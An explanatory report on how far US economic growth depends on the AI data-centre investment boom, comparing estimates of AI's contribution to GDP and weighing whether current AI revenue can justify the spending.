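# The US economy's dependence on AI investment and the effects of an abrupt slowdown

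## How the AI investment boom works and where the money goes

The AI investment boom is the steep rise since 2023 in business spending on data centres, computing equipment, software and power supply for artificial intelligence. Most of the money passes through a few hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta that build and run data centres on a global scale. Their capital expenditure, or capex (a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers), will be about five times as high in 2026 as it was in 2022. This spending is large enough to affect the growth of the whole US economy. Judging how far the economy depends on it, and what an abrupt stop would do, requires knowing who pays whom and how the national accounts record the payments.

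### From a customer's bill to a chip factory

Anthropic, which sells the Claude family of models, is an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. Its best-known rival is OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from enterprises that pay according to use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which cites the company's stock-market prospectus. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion, nearly half of its $11.6 billion revenue, on compute, the industry's word for computing power, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

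Most of that compute is not used to serve paying customers. Kahn puts Anthropic's compute spending for the first half of the year at $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development of future models. (The two articles probably count costs differently, since their figures together imply that Anthropic's compute bill shrank between the first quarter and the second, when the company was growing fast.) Shareholders and lenders fund the capacity for these future models, which have yet to earn anything, in the hope of later revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it compute and buy its models. This is close to circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products.

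OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their computing power from cloud partners, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a dataset guide from the research institute Epoch AI. Some of these partners are neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. But most capacity belongs to larger companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They build for their own AI products as well as for the labs.

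The contracts along this chain bind some parties more than others. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, Kahn reported, and owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. But many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

A hyperscaler pays for a data centre upfront and earns the money back over years. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the other 35% on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. A lab's monthly payments to a hyperscaler therefore cannot cover what the hyperscaler spends on building for it that month. The difference has come mostly out of the cash that the hyperscalers' businesses generate, and that cash is running low. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that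 the operating cash flow of five hyperscalers was growing by about 23% a year and their cash capex by about 70%, so capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter. The third-quarter accounts were close to that extrapolation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' accounts, shows that Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they generated in the quarter. Over twelve months, those three and Microsoft together still had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

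The usual unit of hyperscaler investment is a data centre that can draw one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, priced one at about $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar figure of $38 billion. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, had given a figure of $50–60 billion, which Rasgon thought referred to later, more expensive generations of chips.

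Rasgon estimated that 39 cents of each dollar of that capex buys GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing for AI, and 13 cents buys the networking gear that connects them. Close to a third goes to mechanical and electrical systems, including turbines, transformers, backup power and cooling. Nvidia keeps about 29 cents of the dollar as gross profit, while the foundries that make the processors, chiefly TSMC's plants in Taiwan, get only three or four cents. Memory chips, another large foreign purchase, make up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip by Epoch AI's count, and two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate their supply.

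Power companies receive a smaller but steadier payment. Rasgon put the electricity bill of a one-gigawatt site at $1.3 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes a price per kilowatt-hour little more than half of Rasgon's and estimates all running costs at $0.9 billion a year. On either figure, building and equipping a data centre costs far more than running it for a year, so a halt to new building would remove most of the money in the chain even if every existing site kept running.

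### The size of the boom

*Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, from the asset manager Vanguard, has the longest consistent series. Its 2026 figure includes an estimate for the end of the year, and all later figures are market analysts' forecasts.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change from the year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159bn | +$28bn | 21% |
| 2023 | $154bn | −$5bn | −3% |
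| 2024 | $241bn | +$87bn | 56% |
| 2025 | $416bn | +$175bn | 73% |
| 2026 (partly estimated) | $777bn | +$361bn | 87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1tn | about +$320bn | about 40% |
| 2028 (forecast) | about $1.2tn | about +$100bn | about 9% |
| 2029 (forecast) | about $1.1tn | about −$100bn | about −8% |

Other totals for 2026 are close to this one. In Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), the economist Joseph Briggs cites $794 billion (often rounded to $800 billion), which is the consensus of Wall Street analysts, not the bank's own forecast. The companies' guidance, which Fitzgerald added up at the end of October, comes to $720–740 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some of the gap arises because tallies differ in whether they include Oracle and because some companies count finance leases as capex while others do not, as noted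 in Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. Forecasts have also been too low so far. After the third-quarter results of 2025, Goldman Sachs reported a consensus of $527 billion for 2026.

None of these totals measures AI investment in the United States. They include construction abroad and some servers and warehouses that the companies would be buying even without AI, and they leave out private companies and smaller builders. Briggs tried to correct for these problems, mainly by counting hyperscaler capex above its 2022 level as AI spending and by assigning projects to their announced locations. This gave about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the US. The US share equals 1.8% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year.

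Epoch AI's estimate is lower than Goldman's 1.8%. Juniewicz (2026) estimates in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that AI data centres, computing hardware and networking came to about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure, including non-AI, came to about 1.5% (1.4% in the later summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), compared with an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. The method uses official statistics where possible. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributes everything above the trend to AI, then adds data-centre construction and an estimate for networking. It excludes software and power plants. The estimate also covers only the first quarter of a year in which spending rose fast, which may explain part of the gap with Goldman's figure.

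Other estimates are much larger. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, follows the analysts' consensus and expects hyperscaler capex to run at roughly 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. He compares this with 1.2% for the telecoms build-out at its peak in 2000 and 6.6% for housing in 2005. But the 3% figure divides the companies' total capex, including spending abroad and on things other than AI, by US GDP alone, so the Goldman and Epoch figures are the better guide for the domestic economy.

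### Investment, growth and recession

Statisticians add up GDP from the spending side with an identity:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP because the other terms already include them. When a US company buys a foreign server, investment rises by the price of the server, and the subtraction removes that amount because the server wasn't produced in the US. For example, according to Rasgon's figures, a rack of Nvidia's GB200 systems costs about $5.9 million installed, with $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. If all the hardware came from abroad and everything else from American firms, investment would rise by $5.9 million, imports by $3.4 million and GDP by only $2.5 million. In practice, some hardware is domestic, and infrastructure such as transformers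 can be foreign. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, found that computer imports offset much of the investment in quarters when those imports jumped.

In this identity, GDP grows when the sum on the right is larger this year than last, so a category's contribution to growth depends on how much it has changed, not on its level. Goldman forecasts that US AI investment will be 1.8% of GDP in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Before subtracting imports, that adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to growth in 2027 and 0.3 points in 2028. The contribution is smaller in 2028 even though the level of spending, which jobs and suppliers' incomes depend on, is higher. If the share then stayed at 2.8%, AI investment would add almost nothing to growth, even with spending at a record. If the share fell back to 1.8%, the decline would subtract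 about a point from growth, even though AI investment would be as large a share of the economy as in the boom year of 2026.

An economy that would otherwise grow by 2% and loses a percentage point still grows by 1%, so slower growth is not necessarily a recession. Journalists often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, but the accepted dates for the US come from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private body. Its committee looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, though it makes exceptions for very deep falls. The two most recent recessions it lists ran from December 2007 to June 2009 and from February to April 2020. A fall in AI investment would probably have to pull down other spending as well to cause a recession. Slok argues that the telecoms collapse after 2000 tipped the economy into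 recession, though the mildest since the Second World War.

### Three ways the boom could slow

Discussions of an "AI slowdown" often run together three different events.

AI progress could stall, with new models no longer improving enough to justify their cost. Companies would then lower their estimates of what the next data centre will earn. There is little sign of this in 2026. Soto and colleagues describe capabilities as advancing rapidly, with the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubling every several months.

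Financing could become scarce even while the technology keeps improving. Now that the hyperscalers' capital spending has caught up with their cash flow, they have to fund further increases from savings, new debt or new shares. Lenders can pull back for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rise in interest rates. However, in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic for Epoch AI, Campbell Hutcheson judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

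Governments or labs could also impose a safety slowdown, a deliberate delay or limit on developing more capable AI to reduce its risks. Existing models could stay on sale and existing data centres could stay busy, and the cost would depend heavily on what the slowdown restricted. Investors have begun to allow for the possibility, at least in passing. Fitzgerald, for example, thinks a trillion dollars of capex is likely in 2027 "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

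Economists would call the result of a stall or a credit squeeze a bust, meaning a sudden fall in AI investment and AI share prices caused by disappointed expectations or lost financing. A safety slowdown could also end in a bust, though it need not, because each of the three events can bring on the others. If progress stalls, lenders have less reason to lend. If lenders withdraw, labs cannot buy the compute that progress requires; Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". A legal limit on training would slow progress directly and might frighten lenders too. A stall or a credit squeeze can also make a deliberate slowdown more likely, since a lab that cannot afford its next model, or no longer expects much from it, gives up little by agreeing to wait.

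Readers cannot tell from spending figures alone which of these three is under way. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its expected capex for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, which is not one of the three causes.

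## How much US growth comes from AI investment

Estimates of how much US growth comes from AI investment range from roughly zero to 92%, although most of the economists use the same official data. The estimates differ in which spending they count as AI, whether they subtract imported hardware, and which quarters they cover, some of which were very unusual. Most of the estimates that subtract imports put the share between a fifth and a third, or around half a percentage point of growth a year.

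### The arithmetic of a contribution

A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate:

contribution ≈ share of GDP × growth rate of the category

Suppose technology investment equals 4% of GDP. If it grows by 25% in a year, it adds 4% × 25% = 1 percentage point to growth. If it then levels off, it adds nothing the next year. A 25% fall from the original 4% of GDP would subtract 1 point.

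If half of the spending goes on imported goods, only the American half of any change counts.

| Change in spending that starts at 4% of GDP | Contribution if all of it is American | Contribution if half is imported |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 25% | +1.0 points | +0.5 points |
| Levels off | 0 | 0 |
| Falls 25% | −1.0 points | −0.5 points |

The last column assumes that imports and domestic purchases change at the same rate, which they often don't. If companies bought all of the 25% increase abroad, imports would rise by 1% of GDP and the net contribution would be zero, even though American suppliers received as much as before. The average import content of a data centre is therefore a poor guide to how much AI investment contributed to growth in any one quarter.

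The US also reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Soto and colleagues, whose Federal Reserve note sets out its method in full, use this version of the formula:

contribution ≈ (category's share of GDP last quarter) × 4 × (its real growth over the quarter)

The calculation also corrects slightly for compounding. It uses the share of GDP in current dollars and the growth rate adjusted for inflation. If a type of investment makes up 4% of GDP, a 6.25% rise in one quarter counts as 25% a year before the compounding correction and adds a full percentage point to GDP growth. A few large server deliveries can therefore make one quarter look like a boom and the next like a slump.

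AI investment's share of growth also varies with the overall growth rate. A contribution of one percentage point is half of all growth when the economy grows by 2%, but a quarter when it grows by 4%.

### Estimates for 2025

The best-known estimate is by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software had supplied 92% of growth in the first half of the year, although it made up only 4% of GDP. Without those two categories, growth would have been 0.1% at an annual rate, as Lichtenberg reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (2025). Although the headline refers to data centres, the categories also include office computers and ordinary business software, and they exclude the data-centre buildings.

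Furman's figure does not subtract imports, and the rest of the economy was growing unusually slowly. Official data at the time showed GDP shrinking at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter and growing at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. Newer data, which Brown charts in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), give 0.1% and 4%. If the technology categories contributed the same percentage points as before, their share of this faster growth would be below 75%.

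A longer period also lowers the share. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), by two St. Louis Fed economists, covers the first three quarters of 2025. It counts four categories, which the Richmond Fed lists as information-processing equipment, software, research and development (R&D), and data-centre construction. These contributed 0.97 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports, compared with 0.81 points from information technology in 2000, according to a summary by Peerlabs (2026). The contributions made up 39% of growth in 2025 and 28% in 2000. They are fairly close in points, and the AI boom's share is larger than that of the dot-com boom at its height mostly because the rest of the economy grew more slowly in 2025.

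Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) studied the same three quarters in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, but subtracted imports of computers and their parts from investment in computers, other information-processing equipment and software. This reduced the first-quarter contribution to growth from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contributions in the second and third quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. By the paper's estimate, the average contribution was about 20% of growth over the nine months, though its rounded quarterly figures give a share closer to 15%.

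The cut was so large because hardware imports rose even faster than investment. Real investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025, while computer imports grew at 236%. Most chip-making and much server assembly take place abroad, and many of the servers came from Mexico and Vietnam.

The Bank of Italy figures also weaken a popular claim of 2025, that AI had overtaken the American consumer as the engine of growth. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the three quarters. Technology investment was ahead only in the first, and only before subtracting imports. (The comparison is slightly unfair to technology, because the consumer figures still include imported goods.)

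The gap between gross and net was even wider in the last quarter of 2025. The Fed note's categories contributed 0.75 percentage points gross, but net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. Total growth that quarter is now only 0.2% in Brown's chart, so even 0.14 points would be most of it, though a share of such low growth means very little.

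Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier smooths out some of these swings. The forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics did this for the end of 2025 and attributed about 0.4 percentage points of the year's 2.2% growth, or nearly a fifth, to AI capex, Fortune (2026) reported. The Bank of Italy's net figures for three quarters and the Fed note's for the next two also average about 0.4 points.

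### Estimates for 2026

AI investment contributed more to growth in early 2026. Soto and colleagues count software, data-centre construction, power facilities, and computers and related equipment as AI investment. In the first quarter, these categories contributed 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1% growth after subtracting imports, or about 35%. Before subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, the contribution was about 1.2 points.

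The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has since revised first-quarter growth up to 2.5% in its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). If AI's contribution did not change, its share of growth is now 29%. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives the Fed researchers' estimate as 0.63 percentage points out of 1.6% growth, evidently from another release of the data.

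The Fed estimate subtracts only part of computer imports, because some imported computers go to households instead of businesses and the trade figures do not separate the two. It scales computer imports down by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60%, an extra $10 billion of imported computers would count as $6 billion. The adjustment is reasonable for laptops, but nearly all servers go to businesses. The estimate therefore probably subtracts too little when servers cause the surge in imports, and the 0.73 points may be somewhat high.

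In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley), James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, shows how much the answer depends on such choices by measuring AI's share of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 in three ways. All information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction together account for 50% of that growth. Computers and software alone account for 44%. Adding data centres to computers and software, then subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors, gives 36%. Knightley thinks this last measure is the fairest, and rounds it down to about a third because some of the investment has nothing to do with AI.

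Subtracting imports made less difference here than in the quarterly estimates, partly because Knightley adjusts the value of the imports for the sharp rise in chip prices. The US deficit in these goods has more than doubled in two years, from $20 billion to over $40 billion a month, but part of that increase reflects higher chip prices rather than more chips.

GDP grew at a rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with data, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA had first estimated 3.4%. Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, including the AI buildout. In the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

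Yet the net contribution of AI to this very fast quarter may have been close to zero. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that imports of computers, parts and semiconductors roughly cancel out investment in computers and software. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler estimate that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from growth, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). If both are right, AI investment added about 1.5 points before subtracting imports and almost nothing after. Chinn leaves out data-centre construction, but notes in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that including it, for the years with data, would not change the overall picture.

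Torsten Slok of Apollo gives a much higher estimate for recent growth, about 1.3 percentage points, in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The article does not explain how he treats imports, but his figure is close to the gross estimates, so it is safer to read it as one of them.

| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Imports subtracted? | Contribution | Share of growth |
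|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | No | Over 1 point | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | The same, plus R&D and data-centre construction | No | 0.97 points | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Yes, computers and parts | 0.2 to 0.6 points | About 20% |
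| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres, power facilities | Partly | 0.73 points | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Yes, computers and semiconductors | Not given in points | 36%, rounded down to a third |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Yes, computers and semiconductors | Near zero | Near zero |

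### Problems of measurement

The national accounts don't record AI investment separately, so every estimate uses broader categories. Information-processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers, and even the narrower category of computers includes ordinary office machines. Software is the largest difficulty. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, US companies invest about three times as much in software as in computers, so even modest growth in ordinary business software adds noticeably to an "AI" total. Knightley assumes that AI accounts for most of the recent increase in both computer and software investment, which is plausible for servers but harder to defend for software.

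Soto and colleagues leave out communications equipment because it includes equipment for mobile phone networks and broadcasting, but this lowers their estimate by also excluding data centres' networking gear. They include power facilities, even though many of those serve factories and homes. Juniewicz's method at Epoch AI attributes to AI only the spending above an earlier trend, so it avoids counting every office computer as AI. But the Fed paper warns that such baselines become less reliable as other trends change the underlying demand for computers.

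Carpinelli and colleagues point out that statisticians might also misclassify some servers full of AI chips, recording them as intermediate inputs, which a business uses up in production, rather than as long-lived investments. If a company imports a $4 million server and it is misclassified this way, the accounts subtract $4 million of imports without adding $4 million of investment. Measured GDP is then $4 million too low, because the import and the investment should have cancelled out.

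Nvidia's gross profit is more than a quarter of a data centre's cost, on Rasgon's figures. When an American company imports a server from Mexico, the price includes Nvidia's profit, although much of the work behind that profit was done in the US. The accounts should offset this by recording an export of American services, such as the use of Nvidia's chip designs. If they record too little of this export, subtracting imports exaggerates how much of the money leaves the country. Nobody in this debate has a good measure of the error, but it could be considerable.

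Prices also matter because contributions to growth are measured in real terms. For a given amount of spending, faster price increases mean slower growth in real investment. Computer prices used to fall almost every year, but they rose at a rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). Statisticians have to judge how much of such an increase pays for a better machine. The quality of AI can change faster than any ordinary price index allows for. *Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000% a year.

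#### Purchases brought forward

Tariffs have distorted the timing of purchases. In early 2025, importers rushed to bring in goods before new tariffs took effect. According to CEPR, a Washington research group, this rush lowered growth in the first quarter and raised it later. BEA (2025) calculated that changes in imports of all kinds took 4.70 percentage points off growth in the first quarter and added 5.03 in the second. Axios reports that the Trump administration has largely exempted AI hardware from its broad tariffs, but buyers could not be sure at the start of 2025 that it would.

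When companies make purchases early, gross investment rises in that quarter and grows less in the next. Technology investment grew at annual rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters of 2025. Furman's estimate covers only the first half of the year, so it includes the surge but not the slower third quarter. This is another reason his share is so much higher than the one Rubinton and Patro found.

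Imports can also arrive before the matching investment appears in the accounts. Suppose a company imports a server in December and installs it in January. In December, imports and inventories rise by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. In January, inventories fall and investment rises, and GDP again doesn't change. But an economist who subtracts imports from investment and ignores inventories will find that AI reduced growth in the fourth quarter and raised it in the first quarter of the next year.

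Something like this may have happened in the third quarter of 2026. Kommersant links that summer's surge in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due on 4 December. It reports that computers, chips, components and telecoms equipment made up 28% of all US imports. James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026), based on the first estimate, found that inventories made the big difference from the previous quarter. If some of those inventories were AI hardware awaiting installation, Chinn's near-zero figure is too low. An average over a year or more is much less sensitive to these delays.

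#### Sales of AI services

All of these estimates count spending on AI capacity and mostly leave out what that capacity produces. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore also added up the output of three technology-heavy industries: computer manufacturing, data processing and internet services, and computer systems design. These industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, some 40% of the total. This method includes sales of cloud computing and AI services, but also a great deal of business unrelated to AI.

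When AI investment levels off, new data centres can still add to growth by selling more services each year. Bank of Italy researchers estimate that a rack of AI servers costing $4.5 million to deploy could earn $6.6–10.1 million a year in rent, so service revenue might soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did. This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that the rack is always in use and rented at published prices, while large customers negotiate lower ones.

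Some sales also affect GDP only indirectly. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, but a car maker's is an intermediate input, which affects GDP only through the cars. When an AI lab rents computing power to train a model, the cost should count as R&D, a form of investment, in the national accounts. Estimates that leave out R&D, including the Fed note's, therefore miss most of what labs spend on future models. Rubinton and Patro include all R&D, so their estimate also counts spending on drug trials and aircraft design.

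### What growth would have been without the boom

Karen Dynan, another Harvard economist, said in 2025 that it was fair to call AI the main driver of that year's growth "in a mechanical sense", according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The qualification matters because growth accounting only divides up the growth that happened. It cannot show how much the economy would have grown without AI investment, since the rest of the economy would have behaved differently.

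Furman made this point about his own 92% figure, though people who quote the figure often leave it out. He reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably be lower, and other sectors would have grown more. In "very rough terms", he thought this could offset about half of the boom's contribution. Based on the growth figures of the time, the economy would then have grown at somewhat under 1% in the first half of 2025, which is weak but well above 0.1%.

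Some evidence suggests that AI has displaced other activity. Baker reports that construction firms in several parts of the country cannot find enough workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Other buyers of memory chips have to pay the higher prices. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which influences mortgages and business loans, has risen by about a percentage point in a year. Most commentators attribute most of that rise to AI spending, though Baker suspects it happened because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. Housing investment, which depends heavily on mortgage rates, has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, according to Wiseman.

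Business investment has split in the same way. In Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026), Chinn shows that investment outside the AI-related categories is below its recent peak, while investment within them has kept growing despite high interest rates. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* finds a similar split in company accounts. It divides listed companies into those with a positive view of AI and the rest, and attributes all the growth in capital investment since early 2024 to the first group, while investment by the others shrank slightly.

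AI may not have caused the weakness elsewhere. Knightley points out that construction of chip factories and similar plants declined as a government subsidy programme from 2022 wound down, and that house prices were already too high for many buyers. Tariffs and higher energy prices have also hurt some companies. If these other causes explain most of the weakness, other investment would have stayed weak without the AI boom, and growth would have been closer to Furman's 0.1% than to his adjusted figure.

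If American companies had not bought foreign servers, they would not have bought American ones instead, because US factories make few of them. Subtracting imports is therefore a reasonable first step towards estimating what growth would have been without AI investment, as well as a rule of accounting. Econbrowser similarly argues that imported hardware creates little extra work for American suppliers, while building data centres and power stations creates more.

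*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) combines these effects by running the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, FRB/US, with and without the data-centre buildout. In the simulation, the buildout alone raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the stock-market gains that came with it, which encourage shareholders to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

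These figures describe the level of GDP, not its growth rate. If the 0.3% built up over the roughly three years of the boom, the buildout added about 0.1 percentage points to growth in an average year, much less than the 0.4 points that the accounting estimates give for 2025 even after subtracting imports. Most of the difference comes from the Federal Reserve's response and from the slower early years of the boom. In the model, extra demand in an economy near full employment pushes up inflation, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, and housing and other investment fall.

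Furman stresses that this is one model, not a final answer. The model also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which would add to growth on top of the spending. So far those gains seem too small to change the result much. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found only small effects on aggregate productivity and traced the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The assumption of full employment matters more. If many workers had been idle, the Federal Reserve would have had less reason to raise rates, and the same data centres would have added more to GDP.

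## How much of the spending rests on expected advances in AI

No hyperscaler reports how much of its capex it would keep if AI stopped improving. But customers' payments for AI in late 2026 would cover only a small part of the revenue that equipment bought that year must eventually earn. The rest depends on growth, some of which could happen without better models. For example, a law firm that gives a thousand more lawyers access to an existing model raises demand for compute. The spending rests on expected advances only to the extent that wider use of existing models would not produce the growth needed.

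### What the equipment must earn

Suppose hyperscalers spend $800 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years, and investors require a 10% annual return. Repaying one year's purchases with that return takes five equal annual payments:

800 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $211 billion

If spending stays level, five years' worth of purchases will eventually be in service at once, and they must bring in 5 × $211 billion, or about $1.06 trillion a year, after running costs. This equipment would have cost $4 trillion, enough for 105 to 115 gigawatts of data centres at the prices that Epoch AI and Rasgon give. On their figures, it would cost roughly $95–150 billion a year to run. Customers would therefore have to pay about $1.2 trillion a year, and more if the labs are to pay their staff and make a profit.

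The result depends on how long the assets last. If spending follows Alphabet's split of 65% on six-year servers and 35% on data centres, and the data centres last 20 years, the requirement after five years of spending falls from $1.06 trillion to about $760 billion. *The impossible maths of the impossible maths* makes a similar objection, that a multi-decade asset should not be judged by its first five years. The objection is fair for buildings and power supply, but most of the money goes on servers.

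Servers could also become obsolete before they wear out. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that $431 billion of capital spending needs $180 billion of revenue a year if the equipment lasts five years, and $276 billion if new chips make it obsolete after three. He adds a year's interest at 5% to each year's depreciation (the cost of the equipment divided by its life) and divides the sum by a gross margin of 60%.

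Other estimates of the required revenue are hard to compare because they cover different periods and amounts of equipment. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble*, a post on the investment blog anomalyinvestments, cites JPMorgan's estimate of $650 billion of new revenue a year for a 10% return and the consultancy Bain's estimate of $2 trillion a year by 2030. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia estimates that a single year's capex must earn $1.5 trillion in revenue over its whole life. He doubles Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue to cover the cost of everything else in a data centre, then doubles it again to leave a 50% margin for the hyperscaler and the AI company. Spread over five years, his figure is $300 billion a year for each year of capex.

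Market analysts expect the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion, according to Slok in Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption*. These figures cover all of the companies' businesses, so they aren't an estimate of required AI revenue, but it is hard to see what besides AI could supply most of the extra $1.4 trillion. Slok also warns in *Tech's Trillion-Dollar Internal Inconsistency* that analysts forecast each sector separately and that their numbers contradict each other when added up.

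### What customers pay now

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, Fortune reported in December. Multiplying Anthropic's quarterly revenue by four and adding OpenAI's gives about $118 billion a year, about a tenth of the $1.2 trillion in the example.

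Revenue would take between three and four years to grow tenfold if it doubled every year. That pace is conceivable, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. But Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's revenue barely grew in the autumn.

The $118 billion excludes Google's and Microsoft's sales of AI services. It also excludes the extra advertising Meta sells by using AI, which appears in no account of AI revenue. Adding the cloud companies' sales would count some money twice, though, because the labs are among their largest customers. The equity research firm Inderes estimates in *AI investments still clearly exceed anticipated productivity benefits* that about 85% of the AI industry's revenue is capex passing from one company to another. Anomalyinvestments estimates the industry's annual AI revenue at $50–150 billion, and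 the upper end attributes all recent growth in cloud sales to AI. Even several times that amount would fall short of the revenue needed to support spending of $800 billion a year.

Investors who think today's customers do justify the spending point to shortages. Activant Capital (2026), a venture firm, notes that AI companies keep saying demand is well ahead of supply, and that the annualised revenue of AI start-ups rose from $5 billion to $47 billion in a year. Anthropic's accounts also support this view. According to Fortune, its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, so its customers paid for almost all of its operating costs, including research on future models. A shortage shows that the data centres already running have customers, but it is weaker evidence that there will be customers for those opening in 2028, which companies are ordering at a much faster rate.

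There are also signs that customers will spend only so much on AI. In Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*, Slok reports slower growth in spending on tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for their models. He suspects that demand seemed unlimited only while compute was effectively free to its users. In Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, he finds that companies outside tech have had no financial gain from AI so far. An economist quoted by Ma (2026) in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* also infers from the slow payoff that companies are becoming reluctant to pay for AI.

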